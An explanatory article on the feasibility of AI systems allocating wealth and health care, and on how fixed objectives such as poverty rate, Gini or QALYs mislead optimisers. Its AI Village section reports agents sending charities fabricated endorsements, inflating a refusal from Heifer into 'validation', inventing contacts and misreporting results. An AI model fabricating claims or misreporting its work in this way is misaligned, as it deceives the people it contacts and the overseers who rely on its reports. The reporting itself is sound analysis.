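# Using AI to redistribute wealth and health care worldwide: feasibility and the risks of a fixed objective

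## What it means to let AI allocate wealth and health care

Allocating wealth or health care means deciding who gets money, medicines and treatment when there is not enough for everyone who could use them. Governments, aid agencies, insurers and hospitals already do this through a mixture of rules, judgement and politics, and some now use AI for part of the work. A more ambitious proposal would give AI systems a goal, such as ending poverty or making wealth equal, and let them work out who should receive what worldwide. That would take more data, money and legal authority than anyone has yet assembled. Someone would also have to express the goal as a number, and much of the risk comes from what that number leaves out.

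### Predicting, computing and acting

When people talk about AI "distributing resources," they may mean predicting who needs what, computing how to divide a budget, or carrying out the division.

Allocating wealth and health care involves prediction because nobody has a list of the world's poor and their incomes. Most very poor people file no tax return and draw no regular wage. A model can estimate their living standards from things that are easier to observe, or estimate how much malaria medicine a clinic will use next month. *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, a white paper by Lein, Borah and colleagues that grew out of a workshop of nearly 30 researchers, describes models that identify households at risk of eviction before they lose their homes. It also suggests forecasting food shortages from regional harvests and supply chains, so that agencies can move supplies early.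 Most of its examples come from the United States, where records are far better than in the places where most of the extreme poor live.

Computing an allocation means using those estimates to find the division of a budget that scores best against a stated goal. Planners did this long before modern AI. Machine learning helps mainly when the problem is very large, or when planners first have to learn from data how much good each share would do.

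An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or code, could carry out the division. It might enrol recipients, order the drugs and send the payments. It might also persuade donors to enlarge the budget rather than work within the one it was given. In trials, people have already told AI agents to reduce global poverty. Mistakes are more serious when an agent carries out the division, because it may send the money before an official can correct a bad list.

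Taxing AI companies' profits to pay for transfers is a separate question from letting AI allocate wealth. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the wealth that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might create, from cash payments to shares in AI firms. Any of these could run without an AI system choosing the recipients.

### The allocation problem

Suppose there are *n* people and a budget *B*. Person *i* starts with an income *wᵢ* and receives a transfer *xᵢ*, which is money or goods given without payment in return, ending up with *yᵢ* = *wᵢ* + *xᵢ*. The problem is to choose transfers that maximize or minimize some quantity *W*(*y₁*, …, *yₙ*), where no transfer is negative and the total is at most *B*.

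The quantity *W* is the objective, and the limits on the answer are the constraints. A real programme has many more constraints. For example, every district must get a minimum share, a clinic cannot receive half a vial, and nobody can lose a treatment they are already on. The rule against negative transfers matters because without it the system could, like a tax authority, take from some people to give to others, instead of only handing things out.

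For health care, *yᵢ* stands for a person's health and *xᵢ* for treatment. The problem has the same form but is harder, because a dollar raises anyone's income by a dollar, while a drug helps some patients more than others.

Two people are enough to show how much depends on the objective. Rosa lives on $1.00 a day and Idris on $2.50, and there are 50 cents a day to give away. The poverty line, the income below which a person counts as poor, is $3.00. Here are four things a planner might ask the system to improve:

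- The poverty rate is the share of people living below the line. Rosa and Idris are both below it, so the rate is 100%.
- The poverty gap is the average amount by which people fall short of the line, counting anyone above it as zero. Rosa is $2.00 short and Idris 50 cents, which makes an average of $1.25.
- The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. For two people it equals the difference between their incomes divided by twice the sum, here 0.21.
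- A social welfare function turns everyone's situation into one number, so that a planner can rank whole distributions. A common choice adds up the logarithms of people's incomes. This builds in the assumption that a 10% raise is worth the same to anybody, so that an extra dollar does more for someone poor.

| | Incomes | Poverty rate | Poverty gap | Gini | Sum of log incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
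| No transfer | $1.00 and $2.50 | 100% | $1.25 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| All to Rosa | $1.50 and $2.50 | 100% | $1.00 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| All to Idris | $1.00 and $3.00 | 50% | $1.00 | 0.25 | 1.10 |

A system set to minimise the poverty rate gives everything to Idris, who needs it less. With any number of people, the cheapest way to cut a poverty rate on a fixed budget is always to start with those just under the line and leave the poorest until last. Minimising the Gini coefficient or maximising the sum of logarithms sends the money to Rosa instead. The poverty gap is the same either way, because it counts every missing dollar equally. Economists who dislike that result sometimes square each shortfall before averaging, which gives large shortfalls extra weight. The squared measure starts at 2.13 and falls to 1.25 if Rosa gets the money, but only to 2.00 if Idris does.

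So far the system has had exact figures for both incomes. Suppose it instead has to rely on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from visible facts such as its roof, toilet or radio. Rosa inherited a solid house with a metal roof, and the formula puts her at $3.20 a day. On those figures Idris is the only poor person, so he gets the whole 50 cents whichever objective in the table the system uses. The exclusion error, the share of people who should qualify for help but don't, is one in two.

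The formula's estimate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Income is also a proxy, for being fed, housed and reasonably secure. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work well enough when optimized lightly, but optimizing one hard enough can worsen the outcome it stands for.

### Counting health

Health has no natural unit, so health economists use two artificial ones. One is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1, death as 0 and a year in poorer health as a number in between. A treatment that gives a patient ten more years at a quality of 0.7 produces 7 QALYs.

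The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures lost health, so a planner tries to avert DALYs, unlike QALYs, which it tries to gain. A person's DALYs are the years they lose by dying early plus a weighted count of the years they live with an illness. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies 25 years before a reference age accounts for (10 × 0.2) + 25 = 27 DALYs.

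The weights come largely from surveys in which people compare states of health, so each weight contains a value judgement. For example, two patients might need the only dose of a life-saving drug, which would give either of them ten more years. If one has a lasting disability with a weight of 0.8, treating that patient yields 8 QALYs and treating the other yields 10. A system that maximises QALYs would therefore let the disabled patient die.

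### How large the problem is

The World Bank (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. By that standard, 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world, lived in extreme poverty in 2024. The 2026 figure, on the World Bank's *Poverty* page, is 811 million, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Progress has since slowed to almost nothing, and it has done little for those still below the line. Average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70% since 1990, while that of the extreme poor has risen by 10%, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*.

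People below the poverty line of $3 a day now live on $1.95 a day on average, which leaves them $1.05 short. The poverty gap averages this shortfall over everyone on Earth, which brings it to about 10 cents a day. That is small enough that researchers have costed a plan to close the gap with cash.

These counts can also change substantially when nothing has changed in poor households. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day, which added 125 million people to the total, as Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains. In September 2026 the Bank cut its estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia had replaced an extrapolation. An AI system whose objective was fixed in 2024 as "people below $2.15" would now be using a line the Bank has dropped.

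The number of people counted as poor also depends on how poverty is defined. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, associates having less than $3 a day with going without basic needs such as food and shelter. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes its own index of "acute" poverty, and its head spoke of hunger, missed schooling and homes with no clean water or electricity. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports that the UNDP now counts 1.2 billion people, 51.5 million more than a year earlier. Within three weeks of that count's publication, the World Bank projected a slight decline in poverty. Both can be right because they measure different things, but a system told to "reduce poverty" would appear to succeed by the World Bank's measure and fail by the UNDP's.

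Health is at least as unequal. World life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023, almost back to its pre-pandemic level, according to World Health Organization estimates in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Healthy life expectancy, the years people live in good health, was 62.8, which leaves about ten and a half years of illness or disability in an average life. Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* uses UN projections that put life expectancy at 86.7 years in Monaco and 55.0 in Nigeria. Japan is a fairer comparison because Monaco is so small and rich, but the World Bank data in World Report Now's *Life expectancy by country* still show a gap of more than 29 years in 2024, with Japan at 84.0 and Nigeria at 54.6.

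The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in official aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics. That was 23.1% less than in 2024 in real terms, the largest annual fall on record. Divided equally among the 811 million people in extreme poverty, the 2025 aid would come to about $215 each.

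Donors don't share it that way. Ukraine alone received $44.9 billion, counting money from EU institutions, which is more than these donors gave directly to all the least developed countries combined. There may be good reasons for that, but no poverty measure accounts for them. An AI allocator working for the poorest would need authority over money that governments currently spend partly on their own security.

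It would also have less to work with each year. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that net aid will fall another 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion in 2024 prices. Health aid is projected to fall more than aid to any other sector, to 29% to 46% below its 2024 level, and money for malaria control may fall by as much as 59.6%. Malawi, which gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, stands to lose half of its direct health aid from these donors over the same two years. Dividing the shrinking budget better could save some of the people such cuts would harm, but how many depends on how badly aid is divided now, which can't be determined from the amount of aid alone.

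### Who wants AI put to this use

Some of the interest in AI allocation comes from people who expect AI to create enormous wealth and want it spent on public goals. Francesco Fuso Nerini, a researcher whose case the Environmental Change Institute at Oxford summarises, expects generative AI to be worth trillions of dollars a year and fears that a few companies and countries will keep most of that wealth. He discusses windfall taxes and voluntary contributions from the leading AI firms. He also proposes a fund that comes closer to AI allocation. It would pay people anywhere in the world for verified useful work, such as running a community health project or distributing food, and use AI-assisted evaluation and peer review to decide what each person had earned. The money could come from AI wealth, philanthropy or matching funds. The designers of the evaluation would be setting an objective,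 and applicants would soon learn what scores well.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is about what AI means for the 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

Lein and colleagues want AI to improve public services, but they note that these gains depend on the political climate and that the next election can undo them. Partly for that reason, they also support AI tools that poor communities own themselves. Writing about transport planning, they warn that inequity and poverty are likely to grow where nobody translates equity into clearly specified objectives, with measures to check them. Their warning is a reason not to conclude from Rosa and Idris that numerical goals are themselves the problem.

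## AI agents told to reduce global poverty

On 20 October 2025 the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together on open-ended goals, gave their agents an objective with no numerical target: "Reduce global poverty as much as you can." Over the next twelve days the agents built a website to help people find benefits they could claim, then emailed charities about it, often with made-up endorsements. They reached no users, partly because they were clumsy at computer work, which newer models do far better. But the agents also had no money to give away and no standing with anyone who did.

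### Twelve days in AI Village

The non-profit Sage has run AI Village since April 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and all the agents share a group chat. The public could join the chat at first, but the organisers had ended that by the time of the poverty goal. From then on, they stepped in mainly to set new goals or help stuck agents, according to AI Village's review of its first nine months.

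At least eight models worked on poverty: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, from the third day, Claude Haiku 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; and xAI's Grok 4. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of the 38 hours of work. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that account, and a note on the page says it might contain inaccuracies.

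The agents started with a spreadsheet of benefit programmes, including food stamps in the United States, the PM-JAY health insurance scheme in India and Bolsa Família, Brazil's cash transfer to poor families. They then wrote the eligibility rules as code, so that people could enter their household details on a website and see what they might claim. A benefits screener like this can help because people often miss benefits they are entitled to, although it doesn't increase the money available. It was a reasonable choice for agents with no budget.

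Putting the screener online took the rest of the week. The agents couldn't open files on each other's computers, so they pasted code into the chat. Their first data file held only placeholder rows. One hosting service suspended their account, and another put the site behind a password. On 24 October o3 got a version up, but the link to the Brazilian material didn't work because its address contained an extra letter, and each repair exposed another fault. o3's automatic test for the site may have checked only that each page loaded, not that it contained the right text. The agents spent much of the day verifying the same broken site, and one of the organisers later had to point this out.

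On 27 October Opus 4.1 put up a separate, working screener that covered six countries and more than 15 programmes, though visitors needed a password. The agents had prepared a Reddit campaign, with posts written for particular forums and links to track visitors, but Reddit's network security blocked them from opening an account. They asked for a human helper but did not get one, so they turned to email on 28 October. At the end of the session they counted more than 50 organisations they had contacted.

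The agents spent the last day trying to fix a typing error. A configuration file on GitHub, the site that hosted their code, needed two more spaces at the start of one line. They couldn't save the change in GitHub's web editor, so they tried to send it from the command line. That required an access token (a kind of long password), but the tokens they copied were repeatedly a few characters short. After at least seven attempts, the file was still unchanged when the deadline passed.

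### What the agents told the charities

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers' own check of the emails, shows that only one charity replied, the anti-hunger group Heifer International. Two of its staff separately wrote to turn down two agents. The account's opening summary wrongly lists no replies, though the account later mentions a polite refusal from Heifer.

The count of organisations contacted is also too high. Over two weeks the Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, some to charities about the screener and others to journalists about a puzzle game, a separate goal. The models had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Most of the 300 contained errors or fabrications.

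One of the fabrications began with a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the screener but had also "validated" it, and that they could use this as "social proof." The claim then grew from email to email:

- Sonnet 4.5 told GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, that Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded. In fact o3 had done that.
- Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool.
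- Opus 4.1, which had read its own rejection correctly, ended up telling charities that Heifer was deploying the screener around the world. Its notes held both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim.

False claims passed from one agent to the next, and cheating can spread the same way. The organisers found no sign in the Claude models' written reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone. AI Village later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, across all their goals, and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Stated intent is rare, but that gives a charity little reason to trust the tool, because the email is false whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

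The machine-written account of the goal repeats one of these falsehoods, that Heifer had at least reviewed the screener. Sonnet 4.5 had misread a letter that only turned the request down. An aid agency that supervised its agents by reading their reports would have been misled in the same way.

### From poverty to emails

Nothing the agents did could produce a visible change in poverty within two weeks, but they could count the programmes in the screener, the pages that loaded and the organisations on the list. When the first 50 emails brought only refusals, they sent more, some with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline, although nobody had told them to send as many as possible. Each task was plausibly connected to the goal. The emails, for example, would bring users, who would claim benefits and become less poor. By the final day the agents were working on a problem so far removed from the goal that fixing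 it would probably have helped no one.

The agents may have run out of other things to do, since Reddit had shut them out and they couldn't hand out money. But agents in AI Village also drifted towards countable work at other times, even when they had better options. Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap* that in the project's first month they spent so much time on documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else.

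This is weak evidence about AI agents in general. Each model ran as a single copy with one set of memories, and the agents worked by clicking through websites built for people, which models at the time were particularly bad at. AI Village's organisers say the project proves that certain behaviours can happen, and warn that another run could turn out quite differently.

### Raising money was easier with an audience

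AI Village's agents did better when the goal was to raise money for charity. In spring 2025 four agents, running about two hours a day for 30 days, collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The total, $1,984, is about what nine people would get if donors divided a year's official aid equally among everyone in extreme poverty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work, setting up the donation page, running a Twitter account, sending out a press release and answering questions from the public. The agents had chosen the charities, but the charities' staff decided who got help.

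The organisers repeated the exercise in 2026 with much more capable models, for a similar number of hours. The agents built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the smaller total mainly to a change in the audience. In 2025 most donations came from people who watched the agents and could also chat with them and help them. By 2026 only agents could use the chat, fewer people were excited to follow along, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

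The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. One of them, a Claude Opus model, joined a blogging platform for agents that had 37 writers, and wrote all but 190 of its 187,460 comments. Tekofsky thinks the 2026 models are obviously no worse at fundraising than the 2025 ones, which is hard to dispute given the change of audience. But their greater ability didn't make up for the missing donors, and they used some of it to write comments that no donor would read.

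A project on FablePool had trouble raising money even for its own running costs. FablePool is a website where people pool credits to pay for AI to build something, in stages and in public. In June 2026 Boleslav Březovský, in *Solve social injustice*, asked it for a better way to redistribute wealth, with as little violence as possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew up a plan with six milestones:

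| Milestone | Credits needed |
|---|---|
| Research on past redistribution systems | 2,400 |
| Design of a mostly voluntary system | 2,850 |
| Computer simulation of the design | 3,150 |
| Roadmap and political analysis | 2,250 |
| Specification for a trial in one city | 1,800 |
| Advocacy materials | 1,350 |
| Total | 13,800 |

One backer gave 100 credits. Planning used 10, which left 90 towards a first milestone that needed 2,400. In mid-June the project was waiting for funds, with all six milestones still to do. FablePool is a small site, and its front page lists 527 registered builders and $3,243.65 pooled across all projects.

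Even with full funding, the project would have produced only documents and code. The plan still shows how a model turns a vague goal into things to measure. Březovský wrote about starving children and people bathing in gold. Claude proposed tracking the Gini coefficient and a hunger threshold in the simulation, and food insecurity, work and voluntary contributions in the city trial. These are sensible choices, and several measures are harder to game than one. But the model made them while drafting a work plan, and a city that ran the trial would want to help choose what to measure.

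### Using agents to judge policies

Agents can also advise on redistribution without carrying it out. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, examines what governments could do if AI displaced human labour. It used an automated evaluation with multiple AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that barely needs workers. Such evaluations usually give the agents different roles or criteria and then combine their judgements.

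The researchers recommend a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a threshold a fixed fraction of the shortfall. If the threshold is $3.00 a day and the rate is 20%, Rosa, who lives on $1.00 a day, would get 40 cents, and Idris, who lives on $2.50, would get 10 cents. In this example, the payments add up to exactly the 50 cents available. The formula gives more to the poorer person without anyone having to choose between them case by case.

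In decision theory, a policy's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. A common rule is to pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that retraining programmes score 9 if AI displaces few workers and 2 if it displaces most of them, while cash payments score 7 and 8. Retraining could leave a government with a regret of 6 (8 minus 2), and cash with at most 2 (9 minus 7), so the rule favours cash. The government can apply this rule without knowing which future is coming, but it needs scores it can trust, and in an automated evaluation AI agents help produce them.

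*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies on how they would affect people's agency, democratic power, welfare and resilience, how well they would hold up across scenarios, and whether a government could implement them. Together, these criteria form a much broader objective than a poverty rate, but someone still has to decide what to do when a policy scores well on welfare and badly on agency.

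Adding agents may not improve such judgements. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had language models predict whom a policy on AI would affect and whether it would help or harm them. For 153 policies, they compared separate agents, each predicting for one affected group, with a single prompt that covered every group. The single prompt scored higher with all three models they tried, by 0.07 to 0.12 on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale that weights rare and common answers equally. Letting the agents revise their answers together changed scores by at most 0.02.

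Those models were old by 2026 standards, and predicting the effects of AI regulation is a different task from ranking welfare policies. However, AI Village saw a similar result. When its organisers gave a single agent one of the village's goals, the agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. One reason is that agents tend to agree with each other. On an earlier goal, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, every other agent accepted that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it.

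Le and colleagues could compare predictions with legislative records and expert analyses, but nobody can check the agents' judgments about DeepMind's scenarios in the same way because those scenarios haven't happened yet. The assessment is more useful as a structured list of considerations than as a forecast.

### Mission economies

A more ambitious idea is to let agents trade with each other in a market designed around a public goal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "mission economy," a term from earlier work on steering human markets towards public goals. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind.

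People would first agree on a mission through some democratic process. The market's designers would break it into tasks and attach rewards to them, paid in a digital currency made for agents. An agent that took on a task could hire others, and everyone in the chain who contributed would receive credit for the result. In a mission to end extreme poverty, for example, one agent might organise cash deliveries and pay a second for a list of eligible households, and the second might pay a third for satellite data. Software could check the results and release the payments automatically.

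Tomašev and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because their behaviour is more predictable and a programmer can write the incentives into the currency. They also think a clear mission may be an easier target than human values in general. But they acknowledge that mission-oriented policy has yet to produce results in many areas, and they cite other researchers' criticisms that missions tend to oversimplify complicated problems, give too much power to central authorities and favour particular solutions in advance. Missions can also do damage outside their scope. An environmental mission, for instance, could hold back growth in emerging economies and leave people there poorer.

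Agents might also collect the rewards without doing what the mission's designers wanted. The automatic payments probably make this more likely only if the results are poorly checked, but checking properly whether poverty has fallen is slow.

A household survey a year later could show whether a family had become less poor. An agent that must be rewarded the same day would more likely be rewarded for logging a delivery or completing a form.

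Tomašev and colleagues also consider giving every user's agent the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, so that rich people's agents couldn't outbid everyone else's. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody ended up preferring another person's share to their own. A more capable agent could still bid better with the same budget. People with no agent, who could be most of those a poverty mission is supposed to help, would need another way to take part. The auction would also divide up things that agents use, such as computing power and data, so equal budgets wouldn't make people's incomes equal.

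### Checking a proof and checking a fall in poverty

Large groups of AI agents can solve very hard problems when they can check their own work. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

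An agent trying to reduce poverty learns whether its ideas work much more slowly than one working on a proof. An agent can check a step in a proof quickly and without anyone's permission, and a mistake wastes only computing time, so thousands of agents can try many ideas, most of them bad, and keep the few that work. To find out whether a cash transfer reduces poverty, someone has to raise the money, get it to people and then survey them, usually months later and alongside similar households that got nothing. A mistake can leave a family without food. Global figures take even longer, and the World Bank was still revising its 2024 poverty count in September 2026.

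The two efforts also differed in size and in the models they used. Eight village agents each working all 38 hours would total about 300 agent-hours, while the Navier–Stokes run used as many as 880,000, with models from almost a year later. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results comes from having a proof to check.

Agents have improved greatly since October 2025. By that December, AI Village reported that newer models stayed on task and persisted through setbacks, and GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of inventing resources and abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets. Agents have also become very good at the calculations a benefits screener needs. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests how accurately models calculate American households' taxes and benefits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 95.0% of the amounts exactly right by the end of September 2026, for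 less than three cents a household. A current agent would probably have the screener online within a day and fix the two missing spaces in seconds.

A more capable agent would still have trouble reaching people. Reddit deliberately blocks automated accounts, and an agent that got past the block would be breaking the site's rules. Charities have their own procedures for choosing partners, as Heifer pointed out in one of its replies, and an agent would still have to follow them even if it wrote better emails. More capable agents might persuade more donors, but a ministry that pays benefits would still have to authorise an agent before it could enrol anyone.

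Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at DeepMind, notes a similar lag in the wider economy, which looks almost unchanged even though the abilities of AI agents have grown exponentially. Imas attributes part of this lag to poor coordination between agents, which better models could improve. In poverty reduction, much of the coordination is with people who control budgets and eligibility lists, and they have reasons to be careful about who gets access.

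## Equal wealth and equal health as objectives

When AI Village's agents set out to reduce global poverty, they had to decide for themselves what to count. The objective "Make everyone's wealth equal" leaves a system much less to decide because it specifies one exact result. Taken literally, it would mean moving about 70% of the world's private wealth, most of which isn't money. Making everyone equally poor would also satisfy it. Equal health is even harder to achieve because people can't transfer years of life to one another.

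### Dividing the world's wealth

*Global Wealth Report 2026*, by the Swiss bank UBS, adds up what adults in 56 markets own, mainly homes and financial assets, and subtracts what they owe. The total is about $518 trillion for 3.85 billion adults, so an equal share would be about $134,600.

| Wealth per adult | Adults | Average wealth | Change for each adult | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 1.62 billion | $2,000 | +$132,600 | +$215 trillion |
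| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.58 billion | $40,000 | +$94,600 | +$150 trillion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 588 million | $341,000 | −$207,000 | −$122 trillion |
| Over $1 million | 58 million | $4.3 million | −$4.2 million | −$243 trillion |

Equalizing wealth worldwide would require transferring at least $365 trillion, more than 2,000 years of official aid at its 2025 level. The true figure is a little higher, because some people with $100,000 to $1 million own less than the equal share and would receive money.

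These markets hold over 92% of the world's wealth, but they exclude most of the poorest countries. South Africa is the only sub-Saharan African market included. Dividing the total among the world's 5.6 billion adults lowers the equal share to about $100,000. Fortune (2026) reports a separate McKinsey estimate of $570 trillion for household net worth, which gives nearly the same share per adult, or about $70,000 per person if children are included.

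The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* adjusts for price differences between countries, and its rounded figures imply a larger equal share, roughly €130,000 to €160,000 per adult. But the pattern is similar. The poorest half of adults own 2% of the world's wealth, the next 40% own 23%, and the richest tenth own 75%. Under equality the richest tenth would own 10% of the world's wealth, so they would give up 87% of what they have. The average adult in sub-Saharan Africa would have five times as much as now, and the average adult in North America and Oceania would lose about 70%.

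Many people in rich countries would nevertheless gain. Average wealth in the United States is $696,277, but UBS puts the median, the level that half of adults fall below, at $68,998. With an equal share of $100,000, most American adults would receive money, and so would most Germans. The median Belgian has $277,166 and would lose almost two thirds of it. The amounts would also depend on exchange rates. The euro rose almost 9% against the dollar in 2025, so a system that counted in dollars would have charged Europeans more even if they owned the same things.

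### Why nobody could pay it out in cash

For most people with up to $5 million, the largest asset is their home. Liquid assets, such as bank deposits, shares and investment funds, make up almost half of net wealth in the United States but about a quarter in some of the other rich countries that UBS compares.

To pay everyone in cash, the owners would have to sell homes, firms and shares worth $365 trillion. The only people with enough money to buy them would be other owners, who would be selling too. A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by all its shares, although only a small fraction of them trade on a given day. This is a fair guide to what one shareholder could get, but it greatly overstates what all of them could get if they sold at once. Private wealth is worth more than five years of the world's income, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth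 Inequality*, so buyers couldn't pay today's prices out of their earnings either. Prices would fall, which would reduce the equal share each person received.

A system could divide ownership instead, giving every adult an equal stake in every firm and building. Nobody would have to sell anything, and the stakes would pay an income. By the World Inequality Lab's estimate, world income averages nearly €14,000 a person a year and 47% of it goes to capital, so splitting capital's share equally would give each person about €6,600 a year. Some of that isn't cash, because it includes the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes. Those homeowners would become tenants of everyone else. A small firm might also lose much of its value if the person running it owned no more of it than anyone else.

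Financial assets would be easier to divide than homes, since they are mostly entries in electronic records. Allianz's *Wealth Distribution* estimates that the richest tenth of people in the countries it covers hold 85.1% of net financial assets, an average of €324,640 each. Dividing all net financial assets equally would give each person in those countries about €38,000 at current prices, but would leave the ownership of land and housing as unequal as before.

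### What the measure omits

UBS's measure of wealth excludes people's skills, everything the state owns or owes, and most rights to a state pension. A newly qualified surgeon with large student debts therefore has negative wealth, and would receive more if wealth were equalized than a farmer who owns two cows.

These omissions may help explain why Sweden and India have the same wealth Gini, 0.74. Swedes can count on public health care, schooling and pensions, so they have less need to build up savings. A system that compared only the two Ginis would treat both countries as equally in need of redistribution. It could also make Sweden's measured wealth more equal by converting state pensions into private accounts of the same value, without improving anyone's retirement.

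Public services are very unequal. The World Inequality Lab estimates that governments in sub-Saharan Africa spend €220 a year on education for each person under 25, compared with €9,025 in North America and Oceania. Equal private wealth would leave that gap in place, so a child in Niger would still go to a far worse school than a child in Canada.

### Lowering the Gini coefficient by destroying wealth

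Even with a perfect measure of wealth, a system can make a distribution more equal without giving anyone anything. If four people own $10,000 each and a fifth owns $60,000, the system can make all five equal by destroying $50,000 of the fifth person's wealth.

| Change | Four poorer people, each | Richest person | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 0.40 |
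| Move $20,000 from the richest to the others | $15,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | 0.20 |
| Destroy $40,000 of the richest person's wealth | $10,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 0.13 |
| Destroy $50,000 of the richest person's wealth | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| Double the four and raise the richest to $150,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $230,000 | 0.45 |

A system set to minimise the Gini coefficient would choose destroying $40,000 over giving the four poorer people $5,000 each. It would also reject a change that doubles those four people's wealth if the richest person's wealth grows by an even larger factor.

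Destroying wealth may also be easier than moving it. To pay a billion poor people, a system has to find them, identify them and get money to them. A stock-market crash requires none of these steps, and it would usually lower the Gini coefficient because the rich own most of the shares.

### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. The philosopher Derek Parfit made it central to an argument about whether equality is worth wanting for its own sake. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), he distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians want equality for some other moral reason, usually because they think unequal treatment is unjust.

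Parfit's "Divided World" shows the difference. Half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean that nobody has crossed, and neither half knows the other exists. One half has a well-being level of 100 and the other 200. Would it be better if everyone were at 140? The inequality can't cause envy or give either half power over the other, and nobody has treated anyone unfairly. Someone who still prefers 140 for all, despite the lower average, probably thinks inequality is bad in itself.

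Telic egalitarians also have to find something good in a pure loss. Suppose a storm destroys $50,000 of the richest person's wealth in the five-person example. If inequality is bad in itself, the storm has improved things in one respect, even though it helped nobody. Parfit found this very hard to believe.

Many egalitarians reply that they also value things other than equality. On this pluralist view, the storm makes the world more equal but worse overall. Parfit (2012) answered that a moral theory can be wrong about what makes an outcome better even if its overall verdicts are right. For someone designing an AI system, the overall verdict is what matters, and adding a second value doesn't guarantee a sensible one. Suppose the system's score is average wealth in thousands of dollars minus 30 times the Gini. The five people score 20 − 12 = 8 before the storm and 10 − 0 = 10 after it, so the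 system would rank the storm as an improvement. With a weight of 20, it would rank the storm as making things worse.

The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks the objection depends on the idea that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone. Many people reject that idea in other cases. For example, they think it is bad if a murderer lives happily, even if making the murderer miserable would help nobody.

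Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection, since a storm isn't an injustice. But their view is hard to encode in an optimiser, because an objective *W*(*y₁*, …, *yₙ*) depends only on what people end up with, while a judgement about justice also depends on how they got it. Robert Nozick, whom Parfit discusses, goes further, arguing that most goods already belong to someone and so aren't a planner's to distribute.

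Another possibility is that equality matters because of its effects. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth make a disproportionate share of political donations, according to the World Inequality Lab. If great fortunes let their owners dominate politics, shrinking those fortunes could help other people even if nobody received the money, so it wouldn't be pure levelling down. A system with this aim should measure political influence directly, because the loss of a fortune would change the Gini coefficient by the same amount whether or not its owner had ever made a political donation.

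### Priority and sufficiency

Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, says that helping people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how they compare with others. On this view, there is nothing good about levelling down.

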